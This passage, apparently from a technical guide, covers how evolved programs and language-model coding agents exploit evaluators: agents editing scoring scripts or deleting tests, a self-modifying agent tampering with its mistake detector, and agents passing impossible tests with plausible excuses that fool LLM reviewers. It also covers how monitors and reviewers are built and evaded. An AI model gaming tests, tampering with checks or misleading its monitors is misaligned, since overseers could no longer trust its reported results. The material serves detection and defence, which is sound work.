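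Ofria's original safeguard paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system removed it. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

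He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, so organisms could no longer distinguish the two. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit afterwards.

A simple model shows why this works. If an organism performs a task with probability q, it passes one test with probability 1 − q and later gains the advantage a share q of the time. Its expected benefit is proportional to

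q(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. With n independent tests the benefit becomes q(1 − q)^n, and the best q is 1/(n + 1). Ten tests reduce the highest possible benefit to about 0.035 but don't eliminate it.

Ofria finally tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment instead of relying on a separate test. He removed any organism as soon as it copied itself faster than its ancestors had. This worked because the system now measured the behaviour directly, wherever it occurred.

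### Ways to produce new tests

#### Random inputs

A generator can supply new inputs for every generation, so a program can't succeed by storing the answers. Programs must not have access to the generator or its random seed, or they could predict the inputs.

Changing the inputs adds noise to the scores, so a mediocre program that gets an easy batch may displace a better one. All candidates in a generation should therefore get the same batch, and the search should rescore archived programs before comparing them with new ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used an evaluator that drew one random workload per evaluation, so they rescored the best program of each run to remove this effect.

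Random inputs also tend to miss special cases. If a test of the divisor program draws its first number from 0 to 999, then 0, which made the original program loop forever, comes up once in 1,000 draws. A hundred random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Adding every small input helps. For the median exercise, Zemín and colleagues used all 125 triples of whole numbers from −2 to 2.

#### Metamorphic tests

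A metamorphic test checks a known relation between a program's outputs on two related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. For example, the greatest common divisor of two numbers doesn't change when you swap them. The false divisor program fails this test because it prints 1029 for the input (1071, 1029) and 1071 for (1029, 1071).

Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, added such tests to genetic programming on three problems:

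- In Small or Large, a program labels a number "small" below 1,000 and "large" from 2,000, and leaves the label empty in between. Raising the number must never lower the label.
- In Grade, a program turns a student's score into a letter. A higher score must never give a worse grade.
- In Count Odds, a program counts the odd numbers in a list. Adding even numbers must leave the count unchanged, and adding odd ones must raise it.

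The search ran 100 times on each problem with 25 labelled cases, and another 100 times with 175 metamorphic tests added. The table shows the number of runs that found a program passing all its training tests, and the number whose best program then passed all 1,000 unseen cases.

| Problem | Labelled only, passed training | Labelled only, passed unseen | With metamorphic tests, passed training | With metamorphic tests, passed unseen |
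|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or Large | 94 | 2 | 58 | 7 |
| Grade | 83 | 4 | 74 | 14 |
| Count Odds | 43 | 28 | 32 | 20 |

A program can score perfectly in training and still be wrong. On Small or Large, 94 runs using labelled cases alone achieved a perfect training score, but only 2 of them produced a correct program. Adding metamorphic tests removed many of the false successes, but the increase in correct programs, from 2 to 7, is small enough to be chance. The increase on Grade is more convincing, while on Count Odds the number of correct programs fell.

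Sobania and colleagues consider the ratio of real to apparent successes more important, because a designer can run a reliable search again if it fails. Metamorphic tests improved this ratio in seven of nine settings, but they don't replace labelled cases. With 200 labelled cases and no metamorphic tests, 43 runs solved Small or Large, 45 solved Grade and 81 solved Count Odds.

Some relations also allow degenerate solutions. A program that gives every student a C satisfies both Grade relations, because the grade never moves in the wrong direction. In the log example, adding one error to a log should raise the count by exactly one. Candidate B, which always returns 0, fails this test, but Candidate A passes even though its answer is always one too high.

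#### Comparison with an independent implementation

If another program already does the task, even if it is too slow for normal use, the designer can run it and the evolved program on any number of new inputs and compare their outputs. This is called differential testing. Zemín and colleagues built their extra tests this way, taking the expected answers from reference implementations.

The extra tests worked well with Nopol, another repair tool. With the instructors' tests, Nopol produced 29 patches, of which 6 were correct. With roughly 100 more tests per exercise, it produced 8, including all 6 correct ones. Angelix, a third tool, produced 81 patches with the instructors' tests, of which 17 were correct, and 28 with the extra tests, of which 23 were correct.

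But more tests slow down a search. With roughly 1,000 extra tests per exercise, Angelix often ran out of time and produced one correct patch. GenProg exceeded its one-hour limit on every program with either of the larger sets. A designer can avoid this slowdown by searching with a small set of tests and running the large set only on programs that pass the small one.

The two implementations must be independent. If the same person or language model writes both, they may share a misunderstanding, and comparing them will not reveal it.

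#### Tests evolved against programs

A designer can also evolve the tests. One population contains programs and the other contains test inputs. An input scores well if it exposes faults in the current programs, so the search favors harder inputs as the programs improve.

Evolved tests need a fitness function too, and evolution can exploit it. If an input's score is the number of programs that fail on it, the highest-scoring input may be an invalid one that no program could handle. One remedy is to give each input a score of s(1 − s), where s is the share of programs that pass on it. This score is zero when all programs pass or all fail, and highest when half pass. The evaluator also needs a way to reject invalid inputs and a trusted way to calculate the correct answers.

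There is very little evidence on how well evolving tests and programs together works. Weimer's list of repair systems includes one that does this, CASC, with results for five bugs in about 1,000 lines of code. Qi and colleagues did something similar by hand, writing new tests against each round of GenProg's patches. GenProg eventually produced no patches, so evolved tests could also become too hard for the programs to make progress.

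### What new cases can't reveal

Held-out cases do not protect against evaluator tampering if they use the same evaluator. A program that deletes its references can also delete the held-out references if it can reach them. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* lists a case in which an evolved agent changed a held-out scoring script. Yu and colleagues removed their isolation and file protection to see what would happen. The agent edited the scoring script, and the reported scores were 100% on every measure.

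The PHP tests had a less obvious fault of this kind. PHP's test script is written in PHP, and GenProg's evaluator ran it with the patched version of PHP. A faulty patch could therefore make the script report success, whatever the test contained. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches actually passed the tests.

Testing on new cases also fails to expose a flawed measure. Oved and colleagues compared systems that evolve programs for ordering database transactions. Each workload had 100 transactions, and the score was 1,000,000/(1 + t), where t was the time needed to complete the schedule. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 appeared. The highest-scoring program scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 100 scored 4,386.

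Drawing the workloads at random did not protect the evaluator, because leaving out 99 transactions works on all of them. Two of the 40 runs of the AdaEvolve system found this exploit. An OpenEvolve program was harder to spot because it included every transaction in two workloads and left out about 45 in a third. Its score of 4,973 looked like an ordinary improvement.

Held-out cases can miss the same faults as the search cases, even when the measure is sound. One evolved program in the *SEIS* experiments limited the words a language model could produce. The tests all used English prompts and numeric answers, so the scores didn't change, and the researchers found the restriction only by reading the code.

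The final test should therefore also use a different evaluator, preferably one that somebody else wrote, with its own references and a stricter comparison. Sometimes this matters more than new inputs. In GenProg's experiments with the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported success. When Qi and colleagues compared the outputs on the same inputs, they found that 137 of the 155 accepted patches were wrong.

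## Finding exploits while the search runs

A held-out test at the end of a run can show that the winning program is an exploit, but by then the search may have been breeding new programs from it for days. Bäuerle and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve can run for several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Nobody can read them all, so the designer has to log warning signs and examine a small number of programs closely.

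The mathematicians in the study checked a new run several times on the first day, then once a day or less. They mostly looked at the score curve and the objects the programs had constructed, not the code. A language model had already scanned each experiment's setup for known exploits and caught common ones, but new exploits still often appeared during the runs.

### Warning signs

Every sign in this table can have an innocent cause, so it is a reason to investigate a program, not to delete it.

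| Sign | Possible exploit | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in score | The program skips part of the task | A real improvement, a lucky measurement or an easy batch of inputs |
| Many identical perfect scores | The reference is missing, or one exploit has spread | An easy task, or many copies of a correct program |
| Score beyond a known bound | The scorer accepts invalid output or overflows | Rounding, or a mistake in the bound |
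| Running time or output size collapses | The program does nothing or returns an old result | A faster method or a more compact format |
| Unexpected file or process activity | The program tampers with the evaluator | Temporary files, or tidying up |
| Two measures disagree | The program exploits the measure used for selection | Noise, or a real trade-off |

Scores in AlphaEvolve usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so a big jump late in a run stands out. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a paper on training a language model to write fast GPU kernels, describes a rule for checking jumps. If a kernel is more than three times as fast as PyTorch, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, the system measures it again on another GPU of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

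A search can also find an exploit so early that there is no late jump in score to notice. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited 600 runs. Some were won by the exploit that leaves out nearly all the database transactions, which the search found early. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. The exploit made one search method look five times as good as writing programs independently, without evolution, but after the audit the method's advantage was 2%.

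A known bound is the most decisive sign, when there is one. A common test problem for program evolution is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. For a fixed sum of squares, 26 numbers have the largest sum when they are all equal, which gives

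sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

The best known arrangements score about 2.636. A score of 3 is above the bound, so any program that reaches it is exploiting the evaluator or has hit a bug in it, which is clear without reading the code. A score of 2.7 is possible under the bound but would still need checking.

Programs that do only part of the work are easy to spot if the evaluator records how much they did. In a task about handling requests to language models, the scorer accepted programs that answered only 2% of the requests. Such a program ranked first in 22 of 120 runs. Because the logs already contained the share of requests answered, Oved and colleagues could exclude these programs without rerunning them. They had to rerun the programs for two other tasks, and they recommend storing a number for every candidate that shows how much of the work it did.

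File activity can be harmless. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a folder where they could also edit the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script in six cases, but its solution was correct each time. The researchers think its training taught it to remove temporary files after finishing. Even so, if candidates share files, the run should stop after any deletion.

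The designer can also look for inconsistent scores from a single measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search for identical or very similar patches that had received different grades. Such differences can reveal an unreliable test as well as an exploit.

### The order of checks

A suspicious program should stay out of the pool of parents until the designer has checked it. The cheap, automatic checks come first.

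1. Rerun the program in a new environment with new inputs.
2. Score its output with a second evaluator.
3. Read the code, starting with the changes from its parent.
4. Remove or repair the suspect part and score the program again.

The clean rerun exposes lucky measurements, leftover results and changes to shared files. If the score falls, other programs from the same period may also have false scores. A program that keeps its score may still be cheating. In an early version of CUDA-L1, 82 of 250 kernels did their work in extra streams, which are separate queues of tasks on a GPU. The evaluator timed only the main stream, so these kernels seemed extremely fast, and the measured average speedup was 18 times. A rerun on a second GPU with the same timer would have produced the same false result. The researchers corrected the timer to wait for every stream and added other safeguards, and the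 final system's average speedup was 3.12 times.

The second evaluator should therefore use different code and get its facts from a different source. Oved and colleagues also audited the task of copying data between cloud regions, where the simulator calculated the cost from prices in the program's output. Some plans delivered all the data but understated the prices, so they passed both a clean rerun and a check for missing data. Only a comparison with the real network's prices revealed the problem. One of these plans was the best result from a set of 40 runs.

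Watching what a program does can be quicker than reading its code and just as revealing. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, where earlier methods had often failed. Recordings showed that it never left the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random, and waited until one next to it looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the evaluator checked only for the Oracle's symbol.

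Removing or repairing the suspect part of a program shows whether that part caused the gain. Poudel and colleagues did this by restoring the missing slice in their programs. A fall in score after removal doesn't prove cheating, because removing a real improvement also lowers the score. Repairing the part is more informative. For example, if a program loses its advantage once it obeys the token limit, the advantage came from breaking the limit.

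These checks don't have to cover every program. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and reran a program only if its score would beat the best score that had survived the checks so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200.

### Vesper's reviewing agent

Most evolutionary systems add a program to the archive as soon as it has a valid score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a system that reviews each program first. After coding agents write the programs and the evaluator scores them, a separate agent reads each program's code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged programs can't become parents. The reviewer is always a small, inexpensive model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, even when the stronger gpt-5.2-codex writes the programs.

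The researchers tested Vesper on the 26 circles, with two runs per setting and a budget of 40 million tokens. In some settings, the agents could look up earlier attempts in a database. The program and flag counts below are averages over the two runs, and each score is the better of the two.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs reviewed | Flagged | Best score with review | Best score without review |
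|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 568 | 92 | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The stronger model did find exploits. Without review, its highest raw scores were above 10 billion. The last column leaves out all scores above 3. The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but their evidence comes from two models and one task.

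The paper reports no error rates for the reviewer, so the 92 and 26 flags may include legitimate programs and miss some exploits. The zeros for the smaller model are more believable because its unreviewed runs also produced no impossible scores.

The table doesn't support the researchers' claim that review improved the stronger model's results. Once they had discarded the impossible scores, the unreviewed runs did at least as well as the reviewed ones in all four comparisons. Review also used part of the budget, and with the stronger model the reviewed runs produced about a quarter fewer programs. With only two runs per setting, the small differences in score could be due to chance.

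Surprisingly, the exploits did little damage to the unreviewed runs, even though they could become parents there. This is possibly because Vesper keeps five separate populations and takes 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, so an exploit can't easily take over. For this problem, a rule that rejects scores above 2.88 would have caught the most extreme exploits without a reviewer. A reviewer should be more useful on tasks without such a bound, but the experiment didn't include any such tasks.

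### How well language models recognise exploits

Language models are good at recognising an exploit when it is short and obvious. In *Truthgate* (2026), coding agents cheated 55 times on tasks with impossible tests. A language model that reviewed their work caught all 55, with 4 or 5 apparent false alarms in 202 other cases. It did equally well when it read only the agents' final reports, because the agents openly said in every report that their code handled a test input as a special case, an admission that evolved programs usually come without.

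The judges in the EvilGenie experiments also did well. On 145 clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On nine ambiguous problems, each missed two exploits and raised two false alarms. However, there were only 12 known exploits in total. People mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic method had already flagged, so these figures probably leave out any exploit that every method missed.

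Larger programs are much harder to judge. The tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) contradict the task descriptions, so any solution that passes must have cheated. Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on tasks with a single file. On tasks with many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In some of the missed solutions, the agent gave a plausible excuse. One agent was asked to make a program prefer new setting names to outdated ones, but the test required the opposite. The agent followed the test and described this as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

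*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports even lower accuracy. Its judges reviewed 517 long records of coding work, 268 of which contained exploits. A language model wrote the records, and engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it compared several.

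These percentages are macro F1 scores, not the share of exploits caught. A macro F1 score combines precision and recall separately for exploits and for honest records, then averages the two results. On this set, tossing a coin would score about 50%, while a judge that raised no false alarms but caught only one exploit in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise never flagged an honest record but missed most of the exploits. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it saw ten records at a time.

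Comparison worked best when most of the records in a group were honest. In an evolutionary search, the designer could therefore show the reviewer a suspicious program with its parent and some ordinary programs. The other top scorers would be poor comparisons because they may all contain the same exploit, as the 69 scheduling programs did.

Judges' accuracy also depended on the kind of exploit. They were fairly good at identifying changes to tests, but poor at identifying leaked information or misuse of tools, which required understanding the purpose of the work. Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges often excused an exploit if the agent had disclosed it or the user had accepted the result. All the models they tested date from January 2026 or earlier. Newer models may be better judges, but they may also write subtler exploits.

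### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose that e of N programs are exploits, and that the reviewer flags a share d of the exploits and a share a of the honest programs. The share of flags that are right is

ed / (ed + (N − e)a)

If a run produces 10,000 candidates and 50 are exploits, a reviewer that catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest programs will flag 45 exploits and 199 honest programs, so only 18% of its flags will be right. If the same reviewer looks only at the 20 highest scorers, and 10 of them are exploits because selection has favored them, it will flag on average 9 exploits and 0.2 honest programs, so about 98% of its flags will be right.

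| | All candidates | Top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Programs reviewed | 10,000 | 20 |
| Exploits among them | 50 | 10 |
| Exploits flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Honest programs flagged | 199 | 0.2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 98% |

This is a strong argument for reviewing top scorers closely instead of reviewing every program lightly. It assumes the same error rates in both groups, which may be too optimistic because legitimate top scorers are often unusual programs. But even if the reviewer wrongly flagged 20% of the legitimate top scorers, 82% of its flags would be correct.

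A second check can make a large set of flags more reliable. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about 40 exploits and 4 honest programs out of the 244, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. Running the same model again doesn't produce independent errors, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Deshpande and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model agreed about 90% of the time, and that three different models agreed about as often. A clean rerun or a second evaluator is more likely to make different errors.

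Missed exploits matter more than false alarms. If ten of the top scorers are exploits and the reviewer catches 90% of exploits, there is a 65% chance of missing at least one, and a missed exploit may well win the search. The program the designer plans to use therefore needs all four checks, whether or not the reviewer flagged it.

In CUDA-L1, a language model reviews a kernel only after a large jump in the kernel's score. The model's prompt includes the three most similar cases from a growing database of known exploits. The system also limits how much any single high score can influence training, which reduces the damage from exploits the reviewer misses but also reduces the reward for real breakthroughs.

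*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes the opposite approach, also from training a model. After some small models learned to shuffle a task's sample answers and submit them, the researchers had a language model, o3-mini, check every program before it ran. Flagged programs received a negative reward and never ran. This saves computing time and keeps exploits away from the evaluator, but because every program is checked, many of the flags may be wrong if exploits are rare. Flagged programs also have no score that could later show that the flag was a mistake.

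### When the search exploits the reviewer

A reviewer whose verdict affects selection is part of the fitness function, and the search can exploit it like any other part. Suppose a reviewer always catches nine kinds of exploit and never catches a tenth, and all ten are equally common. At first it catches 90% of exploits. After one round of selection, only the tenth kind is left to spread, so the reviewer catches none of the inherited exploits.

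#### Misleading comments in ACES

*ACES* (2023) describes a search that evolves programming puzzles. The search sorts puzzles into an archive with one cell for each combination of required skills, such as recursion or geometry, and tries to fill as many cells as possible. One language model writes a puzzle for a requested combination, and another labels the skills the puzzle actually requires.

In early experiments, the first model often wrote a simple, generic puzzle and listed the requested skills in its description. The labelling model repeated the list, so the puzzle went into the wrong cell. The search chose target cells evenly, regardless of how many puzzles each contained, so puzzles with rare labels appeared in prompts unusually often. The first model then copied their misleading descriptions into new puzzles. Dharna and colleagues report that this happened when the archive started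 with only three puzzles, and that most cells filled with simple, wrongly labelled ones.

The researchers solved the problem by hiding the original description from the labelling model. In a separate call that didn't mention the requested skills, the language model wrote a new description from the code, and the labelling model used that instead.

The same precaution makes sense when a model reviews code for exploits. The designer can remove comments before the review, but a function name or code that never runs could still mislead the model. Removing comments also makes legitimate code harder to understand, and it doesn't make the reviewer accurate. On 60 puzzles that the researchers labelled by hand, 29% of the model's labels were wrong, and it missed a quarter of the correct labels.

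They therefore also measured the variety of the puzzles with two embedding models that ACES had not used during the search, and ACES still did best. A rival method that had tried to maximise variety according to one of these models did better than its closest relative on that measure, but not on the others.

#### Rainbow Teaming's scoring model

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can correct the model. In an early version, a prompt's fitness was the probability, as estimated by a separate safety classifier, that the answer was unsafe. One of the researchers told Dharna and colleagues that the search found strange prompts that also confused the classifier, which began to label safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled up with prompts that didn't produce unsafe answers.

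The researchers replaced the score with a comparison. A language model now compares the answers to the new and stored prompts and picks the more harmful one. It judges each pair twice, in opposite orders, because such judges tend to favor one position. In a test, the score-based version produced more unsafe answers than the comparison version according to Llama Guard, the classifier it had optimized, but fewer according to GPT-4. GPT-4 was a reasonable second evaluator because it agreed with human reviewers 81% of the time, and they agreed with one another 83% of the time.

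Comparison also has the advantage that it can always favor a better prompt, whereas the classifier's score can't exceed 1. Once many prompts scored close to 1, the search had little left to select for.

But the experiment changed both the judging model and the method, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from comparing pairs. Comparing pairs also takes more model calls and sets no minimum standard, so the better of two worthless answers still wins. A search can also find outputs that fool a judge that compares pairs, as the constant response did on AlpacaEval 2.0.

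#### Protecting the reviewer

Programs can also exploit detectors made of ordinary code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that a self-modifying agent improved its score by tampering with the code meant to detect its mistakes. The detector, like the rest of the evaluator, should therefore run where the candidate cannot access it.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal states of the model writing the code, so comments and excuses in the program affect it less. The researchers report that the monitor stayed accurate while they trained a model against it, but training is a different test from an evolutionary search. The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

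A simpler precaution is to keep the reviewer's explanations out of the prompts that produce new programs, because the explanations show the model what the reviewer looks for. The designer can also use a second reviewer whose verdicts never affect selection. If it starts to disagree with the first, the programs may be exploiting the first. Telling the model that it is being monitored may also help. In the Truthgate experiments, a monitoring notice reduced the number of tasks on which one model cheated from 22 to 8 out of 60.

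### Telling an exploit from a discovery

An exploit, unlike a real discovery, usually loses its advantage when the evaluator changes. Dharna and colleagues list the methods scientists use to tell the two apart: independent replication, mathematical proof, experiment and expert scrutiny.

The circle problem allows an almost complete check. Anyone with the centres and radii can confirm that each circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. The only difficulty is rounding. Vesper's best result is about 0.0002 higher than AlphaEvolve's, and a program could gain that much by making every circle slightly too large if the evaluator tolerated overlaps of 0.000015. A careful checker would therefore shrink the circles until none overlap in exact arithmetic, then compare the scores again.

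Many tasks have no such check, and the designer then needs to understand where the gain comes from. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Another let a run continue to see whether it would produce simpler solutions, which are easier to understand. The designer can also try the same idea on a related problem, such as 27 circles instead of 26. If it fails there, the original result may still be valid, because an arrangement of circles found by luck is still a real arrangement. This doesn't apply to a program that only seemed faster because of a lucky time measurement.

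How strange a solution looks is weak evidence of whether it is an exploit. Some players thought the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol was the operator's mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win under the rules of Go, which was what its designers wanted.

Most tasks have requirements that nobody wrote down. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to control the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The result was real, and no second evaluator would have rejected it, but the physicists asked the team training the network not to use the method again because it might break the reactor. The team retrained the network without access to those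 coils, and it still learned to control the plasma.

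## Repairing the evaluator and the run

Deleting an exploit from the archive leaves the evaluator's fault in place, and other programs may contain the same code or have false scores. After confirming an exploit, the designer should therefore repair both the evaluator and the archive:

1. Stop selecting parents, so that the exploit can't spread further.
2. Save the program with its parents, prompt, inputs and outputs, and a copy of the environment it ran in.
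3. Find the earliest candidate that used the exploit.
4. Correct the evaluator and give it a new version number.
5. Add the exploit to the null candidates that the evaluator must reject.
6. Rescore the archive with the new version.
7. Remove or repair every program that still contains the exploit, or go back to a saved state from before it appeared.

To find where an exploit began, the designer can trace the flagged program's ancestors. In a line of 64 programs, a binary search finds the start in six checks, provided the exploit never disappeared and came back. But the same exploit can arise independently, as the missing slice did in three CacheCraft runs, so the designer should also check the rest of the archive. If the exploit changed a shared file, every score after the change is suspect, whatever the program's ancestry.

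### A family tree with one exploit

Suppose a search evolves programs that choose which tokens of a text to keep, and program 3 is the first to keep all of them. The table lists eight programs in the order the search created them. Program 7 had two parents in its prompt. It took its scoring formula from program 4 and its selection step from program 2.

| Program | Parents | Keeps every token? | Old score | New score |
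|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 66 | 66 |
| 3 | 1 | yes, exploit begins | 95 | invalid |
| 4 | 3 | yes, inherited | 95 | invalid |
| 5 | 3 | no, a later edit restored the limit | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | no | 70 | 70 |
| 7 | 2 and 4 | no | 74 | 74 |
| 8 | 4 | yes, inherited | 96 | invalid |

A reviewer flags program 8, the top scorer. If the designer deletes only that program, programs 3 and 4 stay in the archive with scores of 95. They will keep winning tournaments even if the corrected evaluator scores all new candidates properly, because their scores come from the old version. Tournaments should never compare scores from different versions of the evaluator.

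Deleting program 3 and all its descendants removes the exploit but also removes program 7, the best honest program. Restarting from just before program 3 leaves only programs 1 and 2, so the search also loses program 6, which has no connection to the exploit. Rescoring every program keeps five honest programs, with a best score of 74. The designer can also restore the token limit in program 4 and add the repaired copy to the archive with its own new score.

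Rescoring every program can take a lot of computation. But if the correction can only lower scores and the scores contain no random noise, each old score is an upper limit on the new one. The designer can then find the best program by rescoring in descending order of old score and stopping when a new score is at least as high as every unchecked old one. In the example, this takes four evaluations instead of eight, because program 7 still scores 74 and no unchecked program had scored above 70. The unchecked programs need new scores only when the search selects them as parents.

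A program rescored under the corrected evaluator may still contain exploit code. Suppose a program tries to delete the reference and, if that fails, computes a legitimate answer. The corrected evaluator scores that answer properly, but the program's descendants inherit the deletion code, which may work again after some later change. Evolved programs easily accumulate code that has no effect. Lehman and colleagues explain that such code can even help a program's descendants, because mutations that hit it do no harm. The designer should therefore search the source code for the exploit as well. The search should include old versions that may still appear in a language model's prompts, since Pelleriti and colleagues found that models often restore deleted lines.

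Restarting makes sense when little is left to salvage, for example because an exploit has taken over almost the whole population. How much work is lost then depends on how often the search saves its state. The long CacheCraft runs, of 1,500 iterations each, were allotted seven days on one GPU. Two of them stalled, and Poudel and colleagues couldn't repeat those before their deadline. If such a run saved its state every 100 iterations, a restart would lose at most about 11 hours of work from before the exploit appeared, plus everything after it.

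### Corrections that reject honest programs

A patch can block an exploit by rejecting nearly every solution, including valid ones. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used language models to repair evaluators automatically. One model attacks the evaluator, and another patches it against each successful attack. A third then attempts the task without exploiting the evaluator, to check that the patched version still accepts real solutions.

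To save time on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the honest solver with a stored reference solution. The patches disabled a standard PyTorch function for compiling custom kernels, but the check did not detect this because the reference never used that function. The final evaluator stopped every attack in the test but also rejected every honest kernel. After the researchers relaxed two of its rules, it accepted 98% of one model's honest kernels and still stopped the attacks. Relaxing the rules in an earlier version had raised the success rate of attacks without hints from 0% to 61%.

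The model that wrote the patches identified the problem in the 11th round and narrowed the faulty rule, but in the next two rounds it copied the old rule back from other tasks. A permanent test with a legitimate kernel that used the function would have caught this.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) accept a patch to the verifier only if it meets three conditions: a reviewer confirms that it doesn't weaken a real check or change the task, all stored honest solutions still pass, and a model that hasn't seen the reference or the scoring code still solves the task. In one comparison, a single repair without these conditions cut the pass rate of honest attempts from 94.4% to 83.0%, while with them the rate was 93.8%. In an evolutionary search, honest programs from the archive can serve as the stored solutions.

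### Does patching end?

#### Sims's falling creatures

Sometimes one change is enough to fix the problem. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

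Sims stopped creatures from exploiting falls by letting each one collapse before the test began, without friction or muscle power, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. A centre of mass that drops one metre can gain a speed of up to 4.4 metres per second. The collapse removed the potential energy that every falling strategy depended on, so the change worked whatever the creature's shape.

It didn't protect Sims's other experiments. Swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic pushed them forward. Jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims corrected these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

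#### Krcah's jumping creatures

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well by standing still.

He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being measured, high into the air.

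With z_i(t) as the height of block i at time t, a measure that resists both tricks is

max over t of (min over i of z_i(t))

It records the height of the lowest block at each moment, then takes the greatest of these heights. The heights in the table, in centimetres, are invented except for the first creature's size and jump.

| Creature | Centre of gravity | Block that started lowest | Lowest block at each moment |
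|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless tower, 100 cm tall | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Somersaulting pole, 70 cm tall | 60 | 70 | 1 |

Sims had used the height of the lowest part in his own jumping experiments, and his creatures still exploited the collision fault, so a sound measure is not enough if the simulator is faulty.

#### Punch's carbon structures

The carbon search described earlier never had a working fitness function. William Punch and a group of physicists hoped to find new structures similar to buckyballs, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. When the search put every atom at one point, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physicists' model hadn't ruled that out. The physicists gave up after the search violated the laws of physics a second time.

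The model had passed careful checks, but probably on arrangements of atoms that physicists would normally consider. The search could place atoms anywhere, including in arrangements on which nobody had tested the model. Limiting the search to arrangements like the tested ones might have worked better than ruling out impossible structures one at a time, though it would also have made a truly new structure harder to find.

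#### Two readings of the anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues report that in every GenProg case they describe, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours "eventually" ended the exploits and led to properly repaired programs. Dharna and colleagues are more pessimistic, and advise that objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". In one of their examples, simulated agents played hide-and-seek, and the hiders won by running away forever behind a movable wall. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get over the hiders' walls, and the hiders learned to push ramps out of the playing area through its boundary.

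The two positions are compatible, because Dharna and colleagues are advising people whose projects are still under way, while Lehman and colleagues are describing how certain projects ended. Lehman and colleagues also tell practitioners to expect evolution to reveal one fault after another.

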